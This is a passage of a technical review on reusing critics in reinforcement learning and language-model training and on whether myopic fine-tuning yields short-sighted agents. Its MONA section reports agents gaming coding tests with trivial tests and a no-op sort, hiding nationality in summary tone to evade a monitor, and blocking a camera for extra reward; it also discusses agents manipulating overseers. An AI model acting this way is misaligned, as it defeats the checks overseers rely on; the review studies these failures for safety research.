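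In the first test, a car had to gain momentum to climb a hill, and its mass rose from 0.8 to 1.0 and then 1.2. When the agent continued with its old Q-function, the error jumped after the first change of mass and kept rising after the second. With residuals, the error did not jump after the first change and fell after the second. A maze test used ten tasks in which the walls gradually grew. Agents that trained only on the final maze never found a good route. Continuing with the old Q-function helped with exploration, but the Q-function deteriorated before the final task. Agents with residuals learned the best route.

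Only the third test changed the form of the reward. A simulated object first learned to approach a target, with a penalty equal to its squared distance from the target. It then had to cross a narrow path against a drift, with a fixed penalty for every step. Continuing to train the old DQN did no better than starting from scratch. Adding a residual to an old Q-function helped, using that function as a shaping reward helped much more, and combining the two worked best.

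Part of this gain came from more accurate old values. The residual and shaping methods used a Q-function learned in only 2,000 steps by an algorithm that exploits the simple mathematical form of the first task. The DQN was less accurate even after 10,000 steps. But two other methods used the more accurate Q-function to guide the agent's actions and brought no improvement, so how an agent reuses old values also matters.

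### Mixing several old critics

In *A Method for Fast Autonomy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Sahabandu, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2024) reuse several old critics without training a new one. Their agent estimates each state's value as a weighted average of these frozen critics, and learns only the weights and a new actor. On a 5-by-5 grid with three old critics, it needed as few as 9 episodes to match the best reward that an ordinary actor-critic agent reached in 94. They estimate that learning was up to 22.76 times faster when the shorter running time is also counted. On a 16-by-16 grid with four old critics, it was up to 9.37 times faster.

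The obstacles changed between these tasks, but the reward for reaching the goal did not. The method would work less well if the reward changed, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest old values. If all the old critics value s1 at 9 and s2 at 10, any weighted average of them will too, even after the reward at s2 falls to 1. The actor would keep waiting, like an agent that looks one step ahead with a frozen critic.

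### Trusting old values only where experience is lacking

Mehimeh's method, DQInit, brings starting values from earlier tasks to neural networks. A network has no separate entry for each state, so an engineer cannot set its starting values one at a time. DQInit instead keeps the old values in a table outside the network and blends the two:

blended Q = K · Q_network + (1 − K) · Q_old.

K rises from 0 to 1 as the agent gains experience with an action in a given region of states. After N visits, K is (N/m)ᵖ, where m is the number of visits at which the old value loses all influence. In Acrobot, a task in which a two-link arm has to swing upwards, m is 50 and p is 10. The old value's weight, 1 − K, is therefore still 99.9% after 25 visits and 65% after 45.

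This schedule can delay correcting a value that is too high. Suppose the reward at s2 has fallen to 1 and the network has already learned the correct value of 0.81 for waiting. If the old value is 8.1, the blended value is 8.1 − 7.29K, which stays above the value of taking, 1, until K exceeds 0.974. With the Acrobot settings, the agent keeps waiting until the 50th visit, however quickly the network learns.

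A value that is too low can last much longer. If a greedy agent never tries the undervalued action, K stays at 0, the old value keeps its full weight, and the agent gets no evidence against it. DQInit therefore needs optimistic starting values or random exploration, and Mehimeh's agents use both in some of the tests.

The tests covered Acrobot, Mountain Car and CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart). For each, Mehimeh collected values from 30 source tasks and tested the agent on 30 new ones. The agent could use the blend to choose actions, add a loss that pulls the network towards the blend, or imitate a policy based on the old table.

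Choosing actions with the blend gave a strong start, but performance often fell later in training. Adding the loss improved long-term results, and using all three methods together was the most reliable. Jump-starting from an old policy gave a better start in CartPole, but the advantage faded. Imitating the average of several old networks did badly in CartPole and settled on a mediocre policy in Acrobot.

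Storing tables worked at least as well as storing the old networks and took less memory. The agent doesn't need to keep all 30 tables, since summaries such as the average and maximum are enough to calculate starting values.

The new tasks had the same goals as the old ones but different physics, such as a different pole length. The results therefore show that old values can help when the best behaviour changes only slightly, but the experiments did not test how quickly DQInit would recover from old values that favour the wrong goal.

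## Reused critics in policy-gradient training and in language models

An agent that chooses actions by their Q-values will choose the wrong action wherever its old values favour it. In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, the actor learns from the rewards that follow its own actions, and the critic only helps to evaluate those actions. An inaccurate old critic may therefore only slow learning, or it may change which policy the actor learns, depending on how the algorithm uses it.

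### Baseline or bootstrapped target

A policy-gradient method runs the current policy and changes the actor's weights in the direction

∇ log π(a|s) · A,

where π(a|s) is the probability of the chosen action and A is its advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than expected. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

In its first job, the critic supplies a baseline b(s), and the advantage is the full observed return minus b(s). Summed over all actions, the baseline's average contribution to the update is

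Σ π(a|s) · b(s) · ∇ log π(a|s) = b(s) · Σ ∇π(a|s)
= b(s) · ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A wrong baseline adds noise but doesn't change the expected update, provided that it does not depend on the chosen action.

Suppose the reward at s2 in the take-or-wait task has fallen from 10 to 1. At γ = 0.9, waiting is then worth 0.81 and taking is worth 1. The policy chooses each action with probability 0.5, and a single weight sets its preference for waiting. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to this weight is 0.5 for waiting and −0.5 for taking.

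| Baseline | Update after "wait" | Update after "take" | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.905 (correct for this policy) | −0.0475 | −0.0475 | −0.0475 |
| 8.1 (old value of s0) | −3.645 | 3.55 | −0.0475 |

On average, both baselines move the policy towards taking. But with the old baseline, the agent needs about 5,700 episodes just to reduce the noise in the average to the size of the signal.

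The critic's second use is to complete a bootstrapped target, where its estimate replaces the rewards that the agent does not count. If the agent counts only one real reward, the old value of s1 still makes waiting look worth 8.1. The average update is now 1.775 towards waiting, which is the wrong direction. More data cannot correct this unless the critic changes.

PPO usually combines the two jobs through generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up temporal-difference errors δ:

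A = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

At λ = 0 this is the one-step target. At λ = 1 the intermediate values cancel, and only the baseline remains. With the old critic frozen, the advantage is −7.29λ² for waiting and −7.1 for taking, so the actor learns to take only if λ exceeds 0.987. HuRL's mixing coefficient had the same threshold in this task. At the common setting of λ = 0.95, the actor learns to wait.

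Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, point out that bootstrapping causes no bias if the critic is exactly right. In one test, a language model solves Sudoku puzzles while its critic sees the completed grid. The grid is fixed before the model acts, so the critic can use it to provide a more accurate baseline without biasing the expected update. The model learned much better with this critic than with one that didn't see the grid.

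### An earlier agent's values as a baseline

Rahman and Xue (2023), in *Accelerating Policy Gradient by Estimating Value Function from Prior Computation*, tested old values in the first job. Their baseline is

b(s) = (1 − w) · V_new(s) + w · V_old(s),

where w usually falls to zero during training. If the old agent was a DQN, which has only Q-values, they average those values using the new policy's action probabilities.

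The largest saving came from repeating a task. A simulated walker learned to stand using a value function from an earlier run of the same policy-gradient algorithm. It scored above 800 within 2 million steps, not counting those of the earlier run, while an agent trained from scratch took at least 8 million. When the agent had to learn to run instead, the value function from standing brought only a small gain, which lasted after w had reached zero.

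Values from a DQN also helped PPO in the Atari game BeamRider, where it reached about 4,500 points with them and just over 2,000 without them. The DQN itself still scored higher after the same number of steps, but it took almost ten times as long to run. In a simulated moon landing, values learned without wind helped an agent that had to land in wind.

Rahman and Xue's proof that the old values cause no bias applies to full returns. Their agents use CleanRL's default settings, where PPO bootstraps with λ = 0.95. If the blended values also entered the bootstrapped targets, they could have changed what the policy learned as well as reducing noise.

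### Critics that start as reward models

When a language model trains by reinforcement learning, each token it writes is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. The reward often arrives only at the end, and developers usually set γ to 1. The correct value of an unfinished answer is then the expected final reward if the current model completes it.

Training from human feedback normally involves a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences to score finished answers. Because a reward model turns text into a number, developers often copied its weights to initialize PPO's critic. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that this fails when a model must reason at length before answering. The model's answers became much shorter early in training, and its scores on mathematics problems fell.

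They trace the failure to the reward model, which is trained only on the score at the end of an answer and tends to give incomplete text low scores. A promising first paragraph may therefore get a low value because the rest is missing. As the answer grows, the value rises, and the critic credits each token with an improvement.

For example, suppose a 1,000-token answer is wrong and earns −1, but the critic's value rises steadily from −1 to 0 over the answer. Each token appears to add 0.001. At λ = 0.95, these gains add up to an advantage of about 0.02 for a token far from the end. The final error of −1 shrinks to less than 0.02 for tokens about 77 or more places before the end, so all of those tokens get a positive advantage even though the answer was wrong.

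Yuan and colleagues measured the same pattern in their own runs, where earlier tokens had larger positive advantages. They conclude that this bias made the model shorten its answers. A low λ also slows the critic's correction, because its training targets then consist almost entirely of its existing predictions. With λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the target for a token 100 positions earlier.

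### Value pretraining

Yuan and colleagues propose VC-PPO, which trains the critic before the policy starts to change. The frozen policy generates answers, and the critic learns to predict their full returns from every point in the text. The critic's error falls quickly at first, as its values move to the right range, and then more slowly, as it learns which tokens make success more likely. During main training, the critic continues to learn from full returns (λ = 1), while the actor uses a lower λ to reduce noise.

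The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. All runs had the same limit on answer length.

| Method | Critic at the start | λ for the actor | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | reward model | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | none | – | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | pretrained on the policy's answers | 1 | 29.4% |
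| VC-PPO | pretrained on the policy's answers | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | pretrained on the policy's answers | 0.95 | 41.3% |

The paper's headline gain, from 5.6 to 49.0, comes from comparing runs with different length limits. Value pretraining also stopped the answers from shrinking, which is good evidence for the diagnosis. At λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline and cannot bias the policy gradient, yet this setting did worse than GRPO. Once the critic fits the policy, the benefit of less noise from a little bootstrapping apparently outweighs the harm from the bias it adds.

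Yuan and colleagues argue that using a different λ for the actor than for the critic adds no bias. Their derivation removes the value estimate that the actor subtracts as a baseline, but when the actor's λ is below 1, the bootstrapped returns contain other value estimates, so a wrong critic can still bias the actor.

Training the critic for longer before the main training helped only up to a point. After 100 steps of the main training, the model solved 20.6% of the problems when the critic had 50 steps of prior training, 30.1% with 100, and 25.1% with 150. The paper suggests that training the critic for 150 steps beforehand led to overfitting.

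*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added further changes and raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 5 with ordinary PPO to 60. DAPO, a leading method without a critic, scored 50. When seven of VAPO's changes were removed one at a time, removing value pretraining lowered the score most, to 11, while using the same λ for actor and critic lowered it to 33.

VAPO depends heavily on its critic because of how it sets the actor's λ. For an answer of l tokens it uses

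λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 · l),

which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The actor's estimates thus reach about 5% of the answer's length ahead. The final reward has a direct weight of only about two billionths at the first token, so almost everything the actor learns about the start of a long answer comes through the critic.

### Training without a critic

GRPO avoids these problems by comparing several answers to the same prompt. If one of four answers earns 1 and the others earn 0, the baseline is their average reward, 0.25. Each token then gets an advantage of 0.75 if it is in the successful answer and −0.25 otherwise. The original method also rescales these advantages. An agent trained this way inherits no critic, so old value estimates can't distort its training, but it still inherits the policy and any habits learned in earlier training.

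According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), methods without a critic are now the practical default for language models, partly because a full-sized critic uses a lot of memory. However, GRPO, one such method, does not distinguish good steps from bad ones within the same answer. It also requires several answers per prompt, and it learns nothing when they all earn the same reward.

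### General value models for language models

A critic that worked for many policies could remove the need to train a new one each time. In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) pretrain such a critic on answers from several language models and then freeze it. The critic receives the text it must judge and sample answers that show how the current policy behaves. Their method, DVPO, uses the frozen critic's estimate for each token directly as that token's advantage. Policy training uses no new rewards, so errors in the estimates can permanently misdirect the policy.

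DVPO matched or beat PPO on three tests of chat quality. With an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, DVPO scored 39.2 on Arena-Hard and PPO scored 36.3, and DVPO used less memory and time. With a less thoroughly trained version, the two methods were almost equal. Each base model had its own value model, so the experiments do not show that one value model can serve several model families.

The paper argues that training a critic from a fixed reward model adds no information beyond what is in the original preference data. But the formal result assumes that the frozen model is already accurate for the current policy, which becomes less certain as training changes the policy. The paper acknowledges that fixed guidance may fail when conditions shift a lot.

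Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, show that general ability is not enough to make a model a good critic. GPT-5 estimated values poorly when it had little information about the model it was judging, because the chance of completing a solution depends on which model completes it. Ordinary critics did not improve reliably with size either, as those with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had similar errors when learning the values of one fixed policy, and results varied sharply between random seeds. Shan and colleagues therefore train a critic that reasons in text before giving a score, and include the policy's size and recent success rate in its input.

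A record of past successes and failures can provide the same kind of information. In *V0*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) give a frozen model 256 earlier prompts with the policy's results, and the model predicts whether the policy will solve a new prompt. They tested how often the model ranks a prompt the policy solves above one it fails, where guessing scores 0.5. On prompts it had not been trained on, V0 scored 0.69 to 0.71 for three policies, while ordinary critics scored 0.51 to 0.56. The predictions also transferred to other model designs and to harder problems.

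This is evidence that value estimates can carry over between policies, but V0 estimates value only for whole prompts. Its estimates can help decide how many answers to sample or which model should handle a request, but they do not show which step of an answer went wrong.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, use an enlarged version of this model as part of GRPO's baseline. Rewards are 1 or −1, and after k answers the weight on the group's average reward is

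D/(D + 1/k), where D = max(0, (average − prediction)² − 1/k).

Suppose the model predicts an average of 0.5 and the policy writes four answers. If their average is 0, the gap is small enough to be due to chance, so the baseline stays at 0.5. If all four are wrong, D is 2 and the observed average gets 89% of the weight, moving the baseline to −0.83. A single group of answers can therefore outweigh an old value. Because the weight depends on the same rewards the baseline is used to judge, this baseline is no longer strictly unbiased.

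V0.5 outperformed GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks using four or eight answers per prompt, compared with GRPO's sixteen. With only one or two answers, V0.5's training failed to converge. The value model had learned from earlier training runs of the same base model, so the result does not show how well the method works for an unfamiliar policy.

Venkatraman and colleagues' TETHER also blends a critic with the group average, but it calculates the weight from earlier batches, which keeps the baseline unbiased. The baseline starts as the group average alone and shifts towards the critic as the critic's predictions improve. TETHER beat an ordinary critic in all four tests but did worse than the group average in Sudoku. Its critics were new and had only 20 steps of pretraining. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest pretraining critics on varied policies and reusing them across many runs, but did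 not test this.

### General value models for robots

There is less evidence for robots. Rahman and Xue recommend a general value function for each family of robot tasks, for example one that covers standing, walking and running, but they tested only the transfer from standing to running. The step predictions in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* resemble a general value model, but they serve as the robot's reward, not as its critic. Dong and colleagues' gains from several policies came from reused experience, not from a general critic.

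## Does short-horizon fine-tuning make a far-sighted agent myopic?

Suppose an engineer takes an agent that has learned to plan far ahead and trains it further with γ = 0. The learning target is now just the next reward, so old values no longer enter it, and one would expect the agent to end up short-sighted. It often will, at least in situations that the new training covers. But the question can refer to any of three claims:

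- The objective is myopic.
- The agent behaves myopically in the states that fine-tuning covers.
- The agent behaves myopically everywhere, including in states that fine-tuning never reached.

An engineer can make the objective myopic by choosing the discount factor and the reward. Claims about the agent's behaviour are predictions about how training changes its network, and myopia is much harder to establish in every state than in familiar ones.

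### The argument for yes

The case for expecting a myopic agent has three premises:

1. The best policy for the short-horizon objective does not depend on the agent's starting values.
2. Training reaches that policy.
3. That policy fixes what the agent does in every state.

If all of these conditions hold, the agent ends up behaving like one trained from scratch at the short horizon. They hold for the take-or-wait agent that keeps its values in a table, explores a little and receives only the ordinary rewards. Each condition can fail in larger agents.

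The optimum is independent of the agent's starting values only if the reward doesn't include the old values. If the reward includes a frozen critic's estimate, the agent can stay far-sighted permanently, even with a discount factor of γ = 0.

Ties between actions are a less obvious problem. In a corridor of ten squares, let the only reward be 1 for leaving at the far end. At γ = 0, walking towards the exit and walking away from it are equally good in the first nine squares, because both earn 0. An agent that learned to walk to the exit at γ = 0.9 is therefore already optimal at γ = 0.

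How the agent then behaves under the myopic objective depends on the algorithm. Once a policy-gradient agent's critic has learned the new values, every advantage in those nine squares is 0, so the actor doesn't change and the agent keeps walking to the exit, still appearing far-sighted. A Q-learning agent's values for both directions shrink towards 0, so it loses its preference and starts to wander. SAC's bonus for randomness makes it choose both directions equally often.

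### An actor that lags behind its critic

Training may also take a long time to reach the optimum, or never reach it. Untried actions can keep outdated values. Agents with a separate actor can be delayed further, because the actor does not become myopic as soon as the critic is fully myopic.

Take a policy-gradient agent that waits with probability p, and let θ = log(p/(1 − p)) be the weight that sets this probability. At γ = 0, taking earns 1 more than waiting, so the average update changes θ by

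−η · p · (1 − p).

This is tiny when p is close to 1, because the agent rarely takes and so rarely finds out that taking is better. Treating the updates as a smooth process, the number needed before both actions are equally likely is

[ 2θ₀ + p₀/(1 − p₀) − (1 − p₀)/p₀ ] / η,

where p₀ and θ₀ are the starting values. At η = 0.1 this gives:

| Old probability of waiting | Average updates until it falls to 0.5 |
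|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 130 |
| 0.99 | about 1,080 |
| 0.999 | about 10,100 |

With the same learning rate, a critic can lower its value for "wait" from 8.1 to below 1 in only 20 updates to that value. An actor that gave its old choice a probability near 1 can therefore stay far-sighted for hundreds or thousands of updates after the critic has changed. Algorithms that rescale advantages can shorten this delay, and SAC's actor follows the critic more directly.

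The old critic adds little to this delay. At γ = 0 the advantage is r − V(s), so the critic is only a baseline and cannot bias the average update. A single update could still do harm. If the agent happened to take in its first episode, the inherited V(s0) of 8.1 would give taking an advantage of −7.1 and raise the probability of waiting from 0.99 to about 0.995. But the agent takes only once in 100 episodes on average, and 50 episodes of waiting reduce that value to about 0.04.

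An engineer can also make the lag permanent by freezing the actor. In the IFQL agents that Islam and colleagues tested, the critic can only choose among the 32 or 64 actions that a frozen policy proposes. Suppose that policy proposes "wait" 99% of the time and the critic has become perfectly myopic. With 32 proposals, all of them are "wait" about 72% of the time (0.99³² ≈ 0.72), so the agent has to wait. With 64 proposals, this still happens 53% of the time. Training the critic further doesn't change these rates.

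Islam and colleagues kept the horizon unchanged and froze the policy to protect useful behaviour. In one of their tests, success on the two-cube tasks was 85% when imitation stopped as soon as live training began and 40% when it never stopped. Whether far-sighted behaviour survives therefore depends partly on a choice unrelated to the discount factor.

### A penalty for leaving the old policy

Many developers fine-tune with a penalty for departing from the starting policy, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty changes the optimum itself. In a single state at γ = 0, the agent maximises

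Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π_old(a) ),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the probabilities π(a) must add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot help, so the derivative with respect to π(a) has the same value c for every action:

r(a) − β log( π(a) / π_old(a) ) − β = c.

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = π_old(a) · exp( r(a)/β ) / Z,

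where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new policy is the old one, reweighted by the immediate rewards.

In the take-or-wait task, waiting earns 0 and taking earns 1. If the old policy waits with probability 0.99, the fine-tuned policy's odds of waiting versus taking are 99 to exp(1/β).

| β | Probability of waiting at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 93% |
| 0.2 | 40% |
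| 0.1 | 0.4% |

The two actions are equally likely at β = 1/log 99, or about 0.22. At higher values of β, the agent waits more often than not, however long training continues, even though the reward part of its objective is completely myopic. Longer plans are less likely to be completed because a small drop in the probability of waiting compounds at each step. If a plan needs ten such choices in a row, the old policy completes it 90% of the time and the policy at β = 0.5 only 49%.

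For robots with continuous actions, the penalty is often a squared distance. FQL's actor, for example, maximises Q minus α times the squared distance between its action and the frozen policy's. At the optimum, the two actions differ by the slope of Q divided by 2α. When Islam and colleagues removed this link to the frozen policy, performance fell to zero.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that KL penalties have a weakness as a safety measure, because distance from the starting policy has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. Distance also has no direct connection to how far ahead the agent looks, so if the starting policy is far-sighted, the penalty preserves some of that far-sightedness whether or not the engineer wants it.

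### When the data cannot separate near from far

Optimal behavior on all the fine-tuning data may also fail to show whether an agent is myopic or far-sighted. Suppose the fine-tuning tasks offer a choice between a reward of 2 now followed by 9 on the next step, and a reward of 1 now followed by nothing. A myopic agent and a far-sighted one both choose the first option. A far-sighted agent that already makes this choice earns the highest possible immediate reward, so training does not push it to choose differently.

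The critic does receive a training signal, because its old value for the better option is 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1 at γ = 0.9, and the correct value at γ = 0 is 2. Training will correct this estimate, and the network may generalise and predict only immediate rewards in other states too. A method without a critic, such as GRPO, has no such signal. If a far-sighted agent and a myopic agent act identically on the training data, they receive the same rewards and the same updates.

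*Completion vs Optimality* (2026) simulates a bricklayer who decides each year how hard to work while damage accumulates. Separate groups of policies were trained on the first 13, 20, 30 or 49 years, with ten random seeds per group, and all were tested over the full 49-year career. The main effort schedules were indistinguishable. The paper attributes this to the first policy-gradient update, which sends every group towards the same reactive pattern. Even training on all 49 years did not produce a distinctively far-sighted policy. None of the agents switched horizon partway through training, but the result still gives reason not to infer an agent's horizon from its training settings.

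The premise that the optimum fixes behaviour everywhere is the weakest of the three. Fine-tuning scores the policy only in the states the policy visits. Elsewhere, behaviour depends on how the network generalises, and the evidence on that is mixed. In image classifiers, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the features of unfamiliar images less than those of familiar ones, which would help the old behaviour survive. But Zhou and colleagues found that, after live training with WSRL, the policy had moved furthest in states from the old dataset and stayed close to the old policy in the states it now visited. So in unvisited states, the agent may keep its far-sighted choice, switch to a myopic one, or make a choice that doesn't make sense at any horizon.

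### When approval works like a Q-value

So far, the reward has been purely immediate, but proposals for myopic training in AI safety usually add an overseer's approval, which rates each action by how useful it seems for the future. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, who questioned the value of such training in 2020. His objection starts from a similarity between approval and Q-values.

Suppose the overseer grades every action by its optimal Q-value. An agent with γ = 0 then does best by choosing the action with the highest grade, which is also what an ideal far-sighted agent would choose. The comparison works in the other direction too. Any table of approvals M(s, a) is the optimal Q-function for the reward

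R = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′).

Suppose the overseer in the take-or-wait task gives approvals of 8.1 for waiting, 1 for taking, 9 for moving on from s1 and 10 for leaving s2. With γ = 0.9, the formula gives the task's original rewards: 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 for waiting, 1 for taking, 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 at s1 and 10 at s2. Myopic training on the approvals and far-sighted training on the rewards have the same best policy, so both can favour an agent that works out long-term consequences.

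Farquhar and colleagues prove a similar result for their method, MONA. If the overseer's approval equals the optimal value of the next state, the myopically trained policy is optimal for the full-length task. If it equals the next state's value under an expert's policy, the trained policy is at least as good as the expert's. Cheng and colleagues' HuRL with λ = 0 and Sun and colleagues' one-step THOR work the same way, but with a learned value function in place of the overseer.

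According to the same objection, this kind of training is difficult and may not make the agent much safer. An overseer who cannot wait for the outcome has to predict it, which is far harder than recognising a good result. Predicting it well enough to train a highly capable agent also means anticipating the agent's later actions. If some of those actions would manipulate the overseer, predicting them in detail could manipulate the overseer too, leading them to approve the first step of a manipulative plan.

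Defenders of myopic training concede that it does not necessarily produce an agent that thinks myopically, but argue that it is more tolerant of errors. If a reward function overvalues one state, a far-sighted agent has a reason to steer towards that state from anywhere. If an overseer grades one action too highly, the error directly affects only that action's grade, and the overseer would presumably disapprove of the steps that lead up to it. Critics answer that the overseer's prediction errors are not independent, because one misjudged outcome can inflate the grade of every action leading to it.

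The disagreement is about whether people can grade actions well without in effect estimating their consequences. Both sides accept that the equivalence assumes the agent cannot interfere with its own training signal. If it can, a far-sighted agent, unlike a myopic one, has a reason to seek out states where it can raise later rewards.

The two sides mostly agree on the narrower question of what happens to a far-sighted agent. Setting γ to 0 does not make an agent short-sighted if the reward already reflects someone's judgement of long-term consequences. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* extends the worry from behaviour to goals. It argues that short training episodes can make long-term goals more likely, as long episodes can, if the short ones are designed to produce long-term optimisation.

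### What the MONA experiments show

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both in each. In the coding task described earlier, the ordinary agent's shortcut became extreme after about 500 training steps. When asked to write a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then a function that returned its input unchanged. The agent trained with MONA wrote a function that sorted the list.

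In the second setting, a language model summarises a loan application and then decides from its summary whether to accept the application. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A model that ignores nationality can therefore earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

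The ordinary agent scored higher than that without alerting the monitor. It had learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone and to use that tone when deciding. When the researchers swapped the nationality in otherwise identical applications, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap did not affect its performance.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in a second box for a second reward. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step ahead pushed in one box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirms the contrast between MONA and ordinary training with PPO.

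These results show that myopic optimisation can keep an agent from learning a multi-step scheme. Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether it can remove a scheme that the agent already knows. They started PPO from a policy that always blocked the camera, then trained it with MONA. The agent gave up the scheme and learned to push in a single box, in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch. The published curve is the best of three runs, but the others looked similar.

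This experiment is close to a direct test of short-horizon fine-tuning, and the agent did become myopic. But the approval came from a policy that pushed in only one box and was based on a reward that penalised pushing in a second. The fine-tuning therefore discouraged the old scheme as well as shortening the horizon, so the experiment does not show what a shorter horizon would have done alone. The agent was also tested in the small grid where it had trained.

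An agent can learn the scheme again if approval depends on real outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen model make the decision from the agent's summary and used the result as approval. The agent still optimised one step at a time, but it learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries because the frozen model responded to tone. As with a frozen critic, the foresight came from outside the part being trained.

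Farquhar and colleagues also give an example in which looking further ahead lowers the total reward. In a three-step task, an agent that considers one step earns 91, while one that considers two steps earns −91, because the action that looks worse over two steps is better over three. An agent can therefore earn a high total reward without looking far ahead.

### Myopic learners that still cooperate

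The experiment by Krueger and colleagues, in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, shows how a myopic objective can fail without any inherited values. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always increases the current round's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's by 1. At γ = 0, agents that used only REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, almost always defected. But with Q-learning and 10% random moves, agents in three of five runs kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

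Krueger and colleagues trace this to a correlation between consecutive moves in the data. The agent does not observe its previous move, so it learns one average value for each action. If each action followed defection and cooperation equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent tends to repeat its previous move, so most of its defections follow a defection and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0. This can bring the two estimates close together or even make the estimate for cooperating higher.

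An agent that starts fine-tuning with far-sighted values has another reason to cooperate. At γ = 0.9, always cooperating is worth 0, while defecting once and then cooperating again is worth 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. If the agent never explores after γ drops to 0, it keeps cooperating for 0 per round and never learns that defecting would earn 0.5.

Selection among agents can restore far-sighted behaviour too. Population-based training made γ = 0 learners cooperate, and so did a second REINFORCE loop that adjusted the learner to increase its total reward over several rounds. The loop had no such effect when it counted only one round. Selection could also restore far-sighted behaviour by accident in ordinary development. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes several copies of the take-or-wait agent at γ = 0 and keeps the one with the highest total reward per episode. A copy that still waits collects 10 and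 a copy that takes collects 1, so the engineer keeps the copy that myopic training changed least.

Krueger and colleagues propose rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to the next learner in that copy. Rotation reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary myopic learners, though it still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. Rotation did not work well in their simulation of news recommendation.

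### Evidence from language models

In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model would have earned more by mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality, and conveyed it through tone instead. The researchers suggest that the model was already unlikely to mention nationality before this training, and so hardly tried it. The old behavior survived even in situations that the training covered. It concerned a topic rather than a time horizon, but an old preference for waiting could persist in the same way if a model never tries the alternative.

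Other results support the prediction of myopia. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), language models learned to carry out tasks on websites by imitating their own successful attempts, with at most 5, 10 or 20 steps per attempt. The agents limited to 5 steps in training often stopped too early in later tests, even when they had many more steps available. Agents trained with longer limits did better on sites where the task required exploration, but the limit hardly mattered on simpler sites, presumably because a quick approach works about as well there as a patient one.

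In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) found a similar pattern in models that operate a computer through text commands. The researchers trained these models on a teacher's recorded work, varying how much of each recording they used. Models trained on short openings gave up too soon, those trained on medium lengths learned to recover from errors, and those trained on very long recordings carried on when they should have stopped.

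Both studies limited the length of the training examples, which is different from lowering a discount factor. An agent that imitates a successful five-step attempt still learns from the reward at the end. The studies show that training on short examples can make a language model act short-sightedly beyond the length limits it trained under, on tasks of the same kind. But neither study started with a model that had first learned to plan over long horizons, so they do not show whether an older far-sighted habit would survive on tasks unlike those in the fine-tuning data.

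### An experiment that would decide the matter

No experiment by Farquhar, Krueger or Islam and colleagues tests an agent with far-sighted values in unfamiliar states after lowering its γ without changing the rewards. Such an experiment would require few resources in a simulated environment.

The test states should have a known switching discount, the value of γ at which the better choice changes. If an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait k steps for a reward of R, the two options have equal value when Rγᵏ = 1, so the switching discount is (1/R)^(1/k). The agent must be able to see R and k, for example as a number on each door and the length of the corridor behind it. It could first train at γ = 0.95 and then at γ = 0.5.

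| Reward for waiting | Delay in steps | Switching discount | Best choice at 0.95 | Best choice at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.316 | wait | wait |
| 10 | 5 | 0.631 | wait | take |
| 10 | 20 | 0.891 | wait | take |
| 1.5 | 10 | 0.960 | take | take |

The agent's choices in the middle two rows show its horizon. The other two rows test whether it still understands the task, since an agent that was confused rather than myopic would fail there too. With many such states, researchers could measure the discount factor implied by the agent's choices. An agent that waits whenever the switching discount is below 0.8 and takes whenever it is above 0.8 behaves as though its γ were 0.8, whatever value it trained with.

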